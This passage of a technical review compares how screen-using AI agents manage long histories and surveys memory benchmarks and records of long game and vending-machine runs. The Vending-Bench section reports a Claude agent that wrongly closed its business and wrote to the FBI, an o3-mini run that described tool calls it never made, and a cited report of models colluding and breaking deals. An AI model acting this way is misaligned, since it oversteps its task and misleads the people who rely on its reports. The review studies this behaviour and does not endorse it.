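SCOPE, a much smaller desktop agent, uses a stricter version of the same rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training an agent to avoid hazards such as fake login pages, but it also specifies the context exactly. The agent sees at most three screenshots. When a fourth arrives, the two oldest become placeholders, so the number alternates between two and three. Only the last five turns remain as full messages. For earlier turns, the agent keeps a short description of each action but none of its reasoning.

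Kang and colleagues apply these limits when they collect demonstrations, train the model and test it. REVISION's results suggest that this consistency matters, since a model trained with three screenshots performed slightly worse when run with five. Qwen-CUA is less consistent, because its slices have the same format as its run-time context but a different schedule and different limits.

Each SCOPE training sample contains one step, and the loss is applied to that step's action. In reinforcement learning, a 30-step attempt would therefore have ten times the influence of a 3-step one, so the researchers divide each attempt's advantage by its number of steps. Training sequences are at most 8,192 tokens long in fine-tuning and 16,384 in reinforcement learning.

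With these short sequences, the 9-billion-parameter model's OSWorld score rose from 41.8% to 49.7% after fine-tuning and to 54.2% after reinforcement learning. An agent can evidently improve a good deal on ordinary desktop tasks with a context window far shorter than 128K tokens. The folding's contribution is unknown because every version in the paper has the same context limits.

### Learning what to fold and what to write down

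Qwen-CUA and SCOPE fold by a fixed rule, regardless of what the screenshots show. In *MemGUI-Agent*, the model decides what to fold. At each step it receives the current screenshot and three blocks of text: summaries of earlier steps, a store of exact facts, and a record of the latest step. It then writes a thought, an action, a description of the screen, its intention, and an instruction to fold some range of past steps into one summary. After searching an apartment site, for example, it could replace seven step records with one line saying it found three flats within the budget. To keep an address word for word, it has to use a whole step for a memory action, without acting on the phone.

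The researchers tested these components with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, without any training, on 40 tasks from MemGUI-Bench.

| | First attempt | Within three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text history | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| With a store of facts | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| With folding | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| With screen descriptions and intentions | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| With all three | 40.0% | 62.5% |

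Folding alone helped much less over three attempts than on the first attempt, which fits the idea that a summary keeps the agent on track but can leave out a fact the agent needs. However, there were only 40 tasks, so each one accounts for 2.5 points.

The method also looks better on these 40 tasks than on the full benchmark. On all 128 tasks, the same model's first-attempt success rose from 24.2% to 37.5%, a gain of 13 points, compared with 35 on the 40 tasks. If the figures for the 40 tasks come from the same runs, successes on the other 88 tasks rose only from 29 to 32.

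The token saving is also modest. By step 150, the new format's input was about 1,500 tokens shorter than the ordinary history, which is less than one full-HD desktop screenshot uses. Both versions had already left out old screenshots, which use many more tokens than text.

Smaller models got worse when they had to use the format without training. The 8-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success fell from 12.5% to 7.5%. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,661 of the large model's successful trajectories, which raised its success on the full benchmark from 9.4% to 23.4%. Its decisions about when to store a fact also moved closer to the large model's, but still often differed. Its score on a measure that counts both missed and needless writes rose from 19.9% to 48.0%.

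On the full benchmark, the trained model gained 6 points on tasks of up to 20 steps and about 19 on longer ones, as expected if better memory were responsible. But the comparison is with an untrained model, and fine-tuning on the same trajectories with an ordinary history might have produced part of the gain. The training tasks were also variations on the benchmark's own tasks, though none was identical. On MobileWorld, a phone benchmark with different apps, the trained model scored 17.9%, up from 9.4%. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model of the same size with an ordinary text history, scored only 11.7% on the first attempt at MemGUI-Bench but 38.2% on MobileWorld, so managing context well clearly doesn't make up for weaker general skill at operating a phone.

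### Storing images as files or as pages

A text summary can preserve a price, but it's a poor substitute for a floor plan. Two groups have looked for efficient ways to keep old images available to web-search agents.

LMM-Searcher, the system described in *Towards Long-horizon Agentic Multimodal Search* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), saves every image it finds as a file. It puts only the image's address, and usually a caption, in the context. The agent can load the image later with a tool called fetch-image, so nothing is permanently lost. But it has to guess which images are worth opening, and a caption may not help. In one of the paper's examples, a web page includes a picture captioned "Poseidon visits Percy in a dream", which would not help an agent looking for a particular piece of furniture in the background.

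Du and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on about 12,000 trajectories collected with this system. It scored 22.3% on MM-BrowseComp and 32.9% on MMSearch-Plus, two benchmarks of difficult visual searches. With an added context-management strategy and up to 100 turns, the scores rose to 30.1% and 34.8%. Both versions stored images as files, so the gains come from the added strategy and extra turns and don't measure the benefit of file storage.

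VERA instead turns the history into pictures. When the context reaches 64,000 tokens, a program lays out the older text and images in order on pages, which the model reads through its vision component. The program keeps the most recent rounds at full resolution and shrinks older pages step by step. This preserves the look of a chart or photograph, but small print may become unreadable as the page shrinks.

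In *When History Is Multimodal*, Su, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared VERA with four alternatives, running all five on the same Gemini 3.5 Flash model with a 128K window and no additional training. One alternative kept the full history, so this is the only experiment in the six papers here that includes a long window. The token columns show how many uncached tokens the model processed per task.

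| | BrowseComp-V3 | Tokens | MM-BrowseComp | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 27.3% | 2.61 million | 23.3% | 3.74 million |
| Discard older history | 24.7% | 1.14 million | 21.8% | 1.58 million |
| Drop older tool results | 24.0% | 1.34 million | 26.0% | 1.93 million |
| Text summary | 24.0% | 1.66 million | 21.0% | 2.39 million |
| VERA | 31.7% | 1.22 million | 28.5% | 1.38 million |

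VERA scored higher than an agent given the full history on both benchmarks, while using less than half the tokens. The full-history agent still scored higher than one given text summaries on both, which suggests that the summaries left out visual details the agent needed.

Text searches gave a different ranking. Averaged over four benchmarks, the agent with its full history got 69.0% of questions right, while one that discarded all its older history got 73.7% and one that rendered it as pages got 74.2%. Su and colleagues suggest that discarding the history helps because the agent can attempt the question afresh. A wrong lead may then do less damage than if it stayed in the context. Running out of room at 128K tokens could also have hurt the agent with the full history. The model wasn't trained for any of these strategies, so the results don't show how it would perform after training with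 full histories.

### GrepMem: five strategies and one model

Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, did train a separate agent for each strategy. They used reinforcement learning on the text side of Qwen3.5-9B, with the same recipe, the same 4,000 training episodes and a window of 32,768 tokens for all five. Their own method, GrepMem, writes a summary whenever the context is nearly full and starts again from it. It also saves every message and tool result in a plain-text log, which the agent can search for words or patterns. (Grep is the name of a standard command for searching text.)

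In ContextBench, the agent reads a stream of records, 33,000 to 968,000 tokens long, and gets 24 questions only at the end. Half of the test requires giving exact values, and the other half requires finding or counting entries in service logs. In BCP-Multi, the agent researches three BrowseComp-Plus questions in one session, and in AMA-Bench it answers questions about recorded runs of other agents. The table shows accuracy after training.

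| When the window fills | BCP-Multi | AMA-Bench, streamed | ContextBench, exact values | ContextBench, logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent stops | 0.2% | 26.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Placeholders replace old tool results | 34.8% | 44.9% | 20.7% | 6.6% |
| Summary (SUPO) | 38.1% | 45.2% | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| Summary, notes and searchable messages (MemGPT) | 39.9% | 45.4% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Summary and searchable log (GrepMem) | 46.9% | 46.1% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

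GrepMem scored 95–97% on ContextBench, while the two strategies that discard information scored at most 21%, the largest difference in this literature. The test suits GrepMem well because an agent that doesn't receive the questions in advance can't determine which of thousands of records to put in a summary. MemGPT, an older design that also keeps old messages searchable, did as well as GrepMem on exact values. It scored lower on the logs, probably because its search counts the messages that contain a phrase, while GrepMem's can count individual lines.

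Most of GrepMem's success didn't require training. The untrained model with the same log and search tool scored 93.9% on exact values and 75.0% on the logs.

GrepMem's lead on BCP-Multi is less secure. Before training, the summary agent scored 45.2% and GrepMem 40.9%. GrepMem then gained 6.0 points and the summary agent lost 7.1, leaving GrepMem 8.8 points ahead. The summary agent had scored 42.9% at the second-to-last evaluation, so using that summary-agent checkpoint would have cut the gap by more than half. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that single checkpoints vary by several points.

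On AMA-Bench, every strategy except stopping did about equally well. Many of its questions are about why something happened or how a situation changed, and a summary can preserve that information. About two thirds of the recordings also fit in the window without compression. GrepMem processed 2.3 times as many tokens as the summary agent on AMA-Bench and scored 0.9 points higher. On ContextBench, GrepMem used 19% more tokens than the summary agent and 71% fewer than MemGPT.

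The row for the agent that stops shows only that 32,768 tokens were too few, so it isn't evidence against keeping the full history. A 128K-token window would hold every recording in the streamed AMA-Bench test, but Yang and colleagues didn't train an agent with a window that long.

A screen agent couldn't use GrepMem unchanged, because text search doesn't work on screenshots. The log would need a transcript of each screen or a description like the ones MemGUI-Agent writes, and the search could find only what that text included.

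### What remains of a price from step 5

To compare the losses, suppose a price appears only in the fifth screenshot of a desktop task and the agent needs it at step 40. In the last three rows, the search agents' methods are hypothetically applied to screenshots.

| Design | What remains at step 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Full visual history | The original screenshot, among 39 others |
| Qwen-CUA | The price, if the agent wrote it in a thought or typed it; the screenshot was folded at step 21 |
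| SCOPE | The price, if it was part of an action's description; the screenshot was folded at step 8 |
| MemGUI-Agent | The exact price, if the agent stored it |
| LMM-Searcher | The original screenshot in a file, if the agent knows which one to open |
| VERA | A smaller copy of the screenshot, possibly too small to read |
| GrepMem | Any text that mentions the price, if the agent searches for the right words |

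With Qwen-CUA, SCOPE and MemGUI-Agent, the agent must identify the price as relevant at step 5. With file storage or a searchable log, it can wait until step 40, but then it must detect that the price appeared earlier and search for it. Only the full history and VERA leave the image in the model's input without the agent having to decide to keep or retrieve it, and in a full history the model still has to pick the image out from about 110,000 other tokens.

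A plan is easier to keep than a price shown in a screenshot, because the agent usually writes the plan as text. Qwen-CUA's thoughts from step 3 are still in its context at step 200, so folding the screenshots doesn't remove the plan. Game-TARS also keeps old thoughts, but not old actions. SCOPE does the reverse, so its agent has to infer its earlier intentions from a list of clicks. None of these papers measures planning separately.

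### Equal compute

None of the six papers compares its method with a longer training window at equal compute. Such a comparison would have to give the short-window agent more training. By the earlier calculation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one 128K sequence takes as much compute as 7.8 sequences of 32K, so that agent could train on nearly twice as many tokens. In reinforcement learning, time spent waiting for the software would also count, and folding doesn't shorten it.

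In experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Nong and colleagues, agents with a managed context beat agents with a long full history. Each experiment used the same model for both agents but did not equalize their compute. An agent with a full history normally uses more compute per step, so unequal compute is unlikely to explain why it lost. The experiments don't show whether the result would hold for screenshots, which lose more than text when summarized and take up much more room in a full history.

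## Benchmarks of memory and of long computer tasks

A longer history can raise an agent's score only on tasks that need information no longer on the screen, and few benchmark tasks do. In the phone benchmarks that Liu and colleagues examined before building MemGUI-Bench, only 5.2% to 11.8% of tasks involved memory.

A test of memory must show the agent a fact, remove it from the screen and require it later, with no chance to look it up again. If the agent can reopen the page, forgetting adds a few steps but may not change its score. A test of long visual histories should also hide which facts will matter, because otherwise a one-line note is enough. Testing planning requires a different kind of task, such as Sokoban.

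### The original OSWorld

OSWorld mostly fails this test. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSWorld's tasks take a person a median of about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, and involve 1.35 applications on average. With so few applications, an agent that forgets something can usually look again. Thirty screenshots take about 83,000 tokens, so a typical run would fit whole into 128,000 tokens. However, Abaskohi and colleagues found that agents gain little on OSWorld from more than three full screenshots.

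Agents also have little room left to improve on OSWorld-Verified. The best score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) was 90.2% in August. A high score is good evidence that an agent can operate desktop software, but weak evidence about its memory.

### MemGUI-Bench: recall across phone apps

MemGUI-Bench has 128 tasks in 26 Android apps, and 115 of the tasks require memory. The reference solutions take 3 to 160 steps, with an average of 36.2. In 78.1% of the tasks, the agent has to carry information from one app to another, as in an apartment search that ends in a note-taking app.

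Even here, the agent can often look things up again. *MemGUI-Agent* gives the step limit as 2.5 times the length of the reference solution, plus one. A 36-step task therefore allows 91 steps, enough to reopen an app several times. The instructions also tend to specify what to collect, so an agent can note it along the way.

Scores still fall steeply compared with AndroidWorld, an older phone benchmark in which 5.2% of tasks involve memory.

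| Agent | AndroidWorld | MemGUI-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-S2 | 54.3% | 27.3% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 49.1% | 5.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 6.2% |

The two benchmarks differ in their apps and tasks as well as in memory, so Liu and colleagues also divide each agent's success rate on the 115 memory tasks by its rate on the 13 ordinary tasks. This ratio is 0.45 for Agent-S2 and below 0.1 for most agents. Agent-S2's ratio corresponds to success on 28 memory tasks and 7 ordinary ones, so one more or one fewer ordinary success would change it noticeably.

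A better measure is the retention rate, the share of required facts that the agent correctly recalls and uses. The next table compares this rate with success for Agent-S2 and M3A, two programs that use a large general model to operate the phone and keep a memory of earlier steps.

| Apps in the task | Tasks | M3A, success | M3A, retention | Agent-S2, success | Agent-S2, retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
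| 1 | 28 | 46.4% | 31.7% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 56 | 28.6% | 43.8% | 19.6% | 37.6% |
| 3 | 34 | 29.4% | 35.9% | 26.5% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 10 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 10.0% | 33.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that moving information between apps is the main bottleneck for memory. Agent-S2's figures fit that conclusion, but M3A's don't, because its success drops when tasks involve more than one app while its retention rises slightly. Tasks with more apps may simply contain more facts to get right and more steps where an agent can fail.

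The most relevant result for long contexts comes from changing how M3A runs. It normally sends Gemini 2.5 Pro a separate request at each step. When Liu and colleagues instead kept the whole run in one conversation, using the model's million-token window, success rose from 32.8% (42 tasks) to 51.6% (66 tasks). On a subset of 40 tasks, retention rose from 35.1% to 53.5% along with success, as expected if better recall caused the gain. This is good evidence that a capable model can use a longer history on tasks that need one, but it isn't evidence about training, because the model was the same in both cases.

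Liu and colleagues also report that UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which sees only its last five turns, succeeded in 3.1% of first attempts. The comparison with Gemini is weak evidence about the effect of that limit, because UI-TARS is also much smaller and differs in almost every other way.

Liu and colleagues classified 343 failures in which the agent hadn't run out of steps, and on average attributed 58.9% of them to false or missing memories. They drew these failures from 1,265 runs, which is exactly the number of failed first attempts in their results. If those are the same runs, nearly three quarters of the failures were timeouts, which the classification leaves out. Memory's role in the timeouts is unclear, since some agents may have been going back for facts they had forgotten and others may have been unable to find a button.

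An automatic judge also decides which runs succeed, and on a sample that people had checked, 82.5% of the successes it reported were real. Errors of that size can't explain a fall from 66.4% to 6.2%, but they could easily reverse the order of two agents whose scores differ by a few points.

MemGUI-Bench also allows three attempts per task, to measure learning from experience. Agent-S2, which stores lessons from earlier attempts, rose from 27.3% after one attempt to 49.2% after three. But T3A, which doesn't store lessons, rose almost as much, from 22.7% to 42.2%, so retrying alone probably explains much of both gains.

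*MementoGUI* (2026) tests memory with recordings of computer use, averaging 34.8 steps, in which the agent must choose next actions that depend on earlier events. The agent's mistakes can't change the recorded screens, so poor clicking affects the result less. *MemU-Bench* (2026) tests memory beyond a single task, with 118 vague requests that make sense only given the user's past activity. Its agents build a store of facts before the request arrives, which is a different approach from lengthening the context window.

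### LongPuzzleBench: moves with delayed consequences

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests planning more directly. Its 114 levels come from six puzzle games that the agent plays through the screen, and a single objective can take a person more than a thousand actions. As in Sokoban, the harm from a wrong move may show only several moves later.

The strongest agents solved most objectives, but success fell sharply on longer and harder boards. Seven of ten general-purpose agents solved nothing above medium difficulty. No agent completed the hard version of a game about unscrewing bolts, though a person did. Letting agents write code didn't close the gap, and it makes their own planning harder to measure because a search program can do it for them.

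Length and difficulty increase together in these puzzles, so the decline doesn't show that length itself was the problem. *Learn from Move* (2026) distinguishes length from difficulty for screen agents in general. Its tasks are short, but the agent has to work out hidden rules from the effects of its own actions, much as Game-TARS does with mouse sensitivity.

### OSWorld 2.0: workflows of an hour or more

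OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests memory and planning together with other skills that office work requires. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it made one call at a time. With screenshots of the usual OSWorld size, a full visual history of such a run would take about 880,000 tokens, so a 128,000-token window would hold only the last seventh.

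In one workflow, an agent files an expense claim. It reads a policy document, collects receipts from an email account, matches them with bank charges, and takes personal details from an old report. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working, and some evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask a simulated user before submitting. Yuan and colleagues required a task's difficulty to come from steps that depend on each other, which excludes tasks like archiving 300 messages.

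This is a much better test of keeping track of information than the original, but it doesn't isolate memory. An agent with steps to spare can reread the receipts in the mailbox and the policy on file.

Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, such as a correct amount in a form. The partial score is the average credit earned, and the strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. At launch, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

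Strict scores fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer tasks.

Forgetting would produce this pattern, but so would a constant error rate per requirement. An agent that meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 60% of tasks with 10 requirements, 25% with 27, and 8% with 50. The 108 tasks are also spread over several lengths, so each group is small enough for chance to affect its result.

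Short tasks were not reliably easy either. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard, meaning that five models averaged less than 30% of the credit on them. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

### Scores since the launch

*Qwen-CUA* reports a strict score of 21.2% for Qwen-CUA-Max, a version with over a trillion parameters. This is 0.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's strict score, a difference of less than one task, but Qwen-CUA-Max's partial score is 1.5 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8's.

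Later models did far better. Vellum, a software company, reproduces Anthropic's results for three Claude models on a revised set of tasks from August 2026. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, says that Anthropic modified tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run, so the last three rows below aren't directly comparable with the others.

A completed task earns full credit, so the average credit on unfinished tasks is (partial score − strict score) / (1 − strict score).

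| Agent | Strict score | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several calls per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several calls per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
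| Claude Fable 5 (August tasks) | 36.1% | 72.9% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 (August tasks) | 39.6% | 75.4% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August tasks) | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |

The newest scores come from a further revision, OSWorld 2.1, and cover only its offline tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a partial score of 89.3% for the new model, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (87.2%), Fable 5.1 (83.5%), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (81.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (79.5%). Fable 5.1 scored 5.6 points higher on these tasks than on the August tasks, so part of the rise since launch comes from changes in the test.

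Anthropic's table has no strict scores, and they are hard to estimate from partial scores. If Fable 5.2's unfinished tasks earned 62% of the credit on average, like those of Fable 5.1, it completed about 72% of the tasks. If they earned 80%, it completed about 47%. In the August results, for example, an agent from the company Simular had a partial score of 73.0%, nearly the same as Fable 5's, but completed only 28.25% of tasks, while Fable 5 completed 36.1%.

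The table also omits OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. That model leads Snorkel AI's listing for Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a test of long professional tasks, with 47.5% to Fable 5.2's 46.9%. The exam is a weaker test of screen use, though, since graphical software was the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks, according to Yuan and colleagues.

### Why agents earn credit without finishing

Forgetting, poor planning or a single misread number could each produce a partial score far above the strict one, so the gap alone doesn't show that the agent forgot anything.

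At launch, even the best agents earned less than half credit on the tasks they left unfinished, as the last column of the table shows. Most of these tasks therefore did not fail on just one small detail, which would have left them with nearly full credit. One early mistake could still be responsible, because the steps depend on each other. For example, an agent that reads the wrong account code at the start may then fill in several fields incorrectly.

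GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks with a limit of 150 steps as with 500, so running out of steps isn't the main reason for its failures.

Yuan and colleagues read through the runs and describe five kinds of failure:

- The agent misses or drops information. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and the agent carries on with the old rule.
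- The screen changes before the agent acts, as with the moving pop-up.
- The agent lacks knowledge of the software or the subject. Asked to rebuild a part from an engineering drawing, it produces a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry.
- The agent doesn't check its work, and submits a claim with wrong fields or missing documents.
- The agent forgets details it collected early on, because it kept them only in its reasoning or in a compressed version of it.

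A longer memory would clearly help with forgetting and sometimes with dropped information, but it would not help when the agent clicks too late or never reads a message.

To find out where agents fail, Yuan and colleagues also labelled runs by three models according to whether the agent handled a given difficulty, failed because of it, or never reached it. The last label keeps them from blaming a hard final step for a run that had already gone wrong. The models were weakest where they had to infer unstated information, track many items, resolve contradictions or notice changes. Tracking 40 purchase orders requires memory, but an agent can also fail at it by misreading one.

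Separating the causes requires an experiment. Researchers could save the state of the computer and the agent's context just before its first serious mistake, then restart from there with one change. Suppose the agent is about to enter the wrong daily allowance in an expense claim. If it read the correct figure 100 steps earlier and a reminder is enough to fix the claim, it had probably forgotten the figure. If it wrote down the wrong figure when it first opened the expense policy, it misread the page. If it never opened the policy, the fault lies in its plan or its attention to the instructions. MemGUI-Bench's retention rate helps separate these causes, but it would not distinguish a misread price from a forgotten one.

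### Whether scores follow the training window

We can't tell from these scores whether longer training sequences help. Anthropic's announcement, for example, doesn't give the training sequence length for any of the models it compares, so nobody can plot the leading scores against it. Even with those figures, the models would differ in size, training data, reasoning effort and tools.

Scores vary widely even when the window stays the same. Allowing Claude Opus 4.7 several tool calls per step raised its strict score from 13.9% to 18.2%, while the average number of steps fell from 318 to 161, which means it made about half as many observations. Qwen-CUA-Max scored 2.7 points more than the smaller Qwen-CUA with the same limit of 20 screenshots. The surrounding program also matters. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that adds command-line tools to screen control on OSWorld 2.0, and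 a model that can search a folder with one command has much less to remember.

M3A's result on MemGUI-Bench comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it varies the context length at run time, not in training. Comparing Game-TARS trained at 32,000 tokens with Game-TARS trained at 128,000, as suggested, would isolate the effect of training length. The benchmark would also need to record how many steps pass between when the agent sees a fact and when it uses it. If long training helps memory, the advantage should grow with the number of steps. MemGUI-Bench breaks its scores down by difficulty and number of apps, which are only rough substitutes. OSWorld 2.0 uses the time a person would need, but a three-hour task may never require the agent to recall anything from more than ten steps ago.

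## Records of long runs: repeated actions and accumulating errors

The record of a single long run can show how an agent's failure develops, which a benchmark's failure rate does not. In several published records, an agent keeps going for hours or days without progress, repeating moves that have already failed or relying on a false statement in its own notes.

### Gemini 2.5 and Pokémon Blue

In March 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played the Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. The model finished the game after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run with a fixed harness took 406.5 hours. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes both runs and notes that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended toward "repeating actions from its vast history rather than synthesizing novel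 plans".

Google calls this observation anecdotal and doesn't count the repeats at different context lengths. The repetition could also be a cause of the long context rather than a result of it, since an agent stuck at an obstacle fills its context with similar moves. Long inputs also weren't always a problem. A separate instance of Gemini, which Zhang set up only to find routes, often worked through more than 100,000 tokens and found paths of up to 50 moves, or 150 in the extreme case.

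Every 100 turns of the game, the harness replaced the stored actions in the agent's context with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the existing summaries again. The context also held the agent's current goals and a text map that recorded how often the agent had visited each tile. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini read the same context and criticised the agent's play.

Very little of this was visual. Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy screen, so the harness described the scene in text, using data from the game's memory. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the agent played about as well as before. Google's observation is therefore about long text histories, and a history of 300 screenshots might cause different problems.

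*Gemini 2.5* also describes "context poisoning", in which false information gets into the goals and summaries. The agent spent many hours in Pokémon Blue looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. Later remakes require the tea, but Pokémon Blue has none, and its guard wants a drink from a vending machine. Summaries can make such a mistake last longer because each one may copy it from the one before, long after the original turns are gone. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game, which seems to have prevented some of these errors.

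### Newer models and the same kind of game

Newer models finish these games, but they still get stuck. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini has also completed Pokémon Yellow Legacy and Pokémon Crystal, using a harness that people kept improving. Zhang later raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Crystal on his stream. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and finished the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four.

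Anthropic's Claude models played Pokémon Red with less help, and viewers recorded their failures in more detail. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) reports that the model noticed repeated events in its context much sooner than its predecessors did. Even so, it spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling a gym looking for a way in. It then left, played elsewhere for more than 13,000 steps, and found the entrance almost as soon as it came back. This may be because the failed attempts had dropped out of its context, but the record isn't enough to rule out luck.

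When playing Pokemon, Claude relied on its written notes for anything older than its context, and one false note could hold it up for days. *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* (2026), which Julian Bradshaw edited and a friend mostly wrote, reports that Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored a key on the floor. It spent another 112,000 in a mansion, where it kept recording the wrong switches for the barriers. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave, Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months.

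Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. The authors think it breaks out of loops faster than Opus 4.5, though they say this is hard to measure. They give more credit to its vision, because it could see the floor switches in Victory Road that earlier models had missed. A viewer replied that Opus 4.6 could see the switches too, but often dismissed them as decoration and once deleted its note on what a switch looked like. Months spent pushing boulders could therefore result from poor vision, poor reasoning or a lost note.

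The harness had also changed, so Opus 4.7 could zoom in, save screenshots, and queue more button presses in one step. In one town it used a saved screenshot to correct its guess about which building was the Pokémon Center. This is a small example of visual history helping an agent, but the authors don't think the tool determined the outcome.

Opus 4.5 left behind an item that it would need much later to push boulders. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow Up* calls this a clear failure of long-term planning, but also reports that the model later identified what it had missed and quickly went back for it.

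The records show that strong models can repeat themselves for a very long time, but not how often this happens, because each record consists of one or two expensive runs in a game described in the models' training data. On an archived page about his stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark. The records also can't show whether longer training sequences would help, and neither can benchmark scores for different models.

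### Vending-Bench and the full context

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests several models on the same long task, with five runs per model. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and pays a daily fee of $2. It emails suppliers, sets prices, and instructs a helper to restock the machine. The agent's context holds only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it can save notes and search them. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages.

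The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. In its worst run, however, it sold nothing. The agent had assumed that an order would be in the storeroom on the morning of its delivery date. When the helper couldn't find the goods, the agent declared the business closed, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. It then saw that the $2 fee was still being charged and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Other models broke down after the same misunderstanding, and one o3-mini run spent about 1,300 messages describing tool calls instead of making them.

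Backlund and Petersson tested whether long inputs caused the breakdowns by comparing the day sales stopped with the day the 30,000-token context filled up. Both days are averages over each model's runs.

| Model | Sales stop | Context full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 102 | day 51 |
| o3-mini | day 86 | day 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | day 71 | day 57 |
| GPT-4o | day 65 | day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | day 50 | day 47 |
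| Gemini 1.5 Pro | day 35 | day 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | day 25 | day 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | day 15 | day 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | day 8 | day 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, which the researchers take as evidence against a simple explanation based on input length. But the correlation rises to 0.81 when Gemini 2.0 Pro is excluded. The higher figure doesn't prove that input length is the cause, because a model that uses few tokens per day will tend to have late dates in both columns.

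Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context had stopped growing, so growing input can't explain why it then broke down. Two other models stopped selling well before their contexts were full. All the models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than the 30,000 they received.

This is evidence against the idea that the input got too long, but weaker evidence against forgetting. Once the context is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so the agent may lose something important on any later day. The recorded breakdowns mostly don't look like forgetting, though, because they begin when the agent misreads a recent delivery notice.

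In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that kept 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history did worse than those that kept 10,000. With only five runs per setting and very uneven results, the test is weak evidence that more history does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that these agents needed more.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds complications such as dishonest suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in a competitive version. Newer models can evidently run the business for much longer, but the rules have changed, so their results can't be compared directly with those from 2025. It is also hard to tell from a final balance why an agent did well or badly, a problem *AutoVend* (2026) points out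 in such tests generally.

In *MerchantBench* (2026), eight models managed an online store for a simulated year, and the best setup earned 27.3% of the human average.

### Planting errors in a model's history

In a natural run, a longer history usually contains more mistakes, so the effects of length and of past errors are hard to separate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated them with a simple text task. The model receives a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, adds its number to a running total, and reports the new total. The task supplies the steps and the numbers, so the model doesn't need planning or outside knowledge.

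As with the requirements in OSWorld 2.0, longer tasks would fail more often even if the error rate stayed constant. A model that gets each step right with probability p has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps without a mistake, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. But the models in this test also became less accurate as the runs went on. Qwen3-32B without reasoning, the best model in the first test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns.

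Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the model's earlier answers. They made a chosen share of them wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. The comparison has two parts:

- With a fully correct history, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the longer input.
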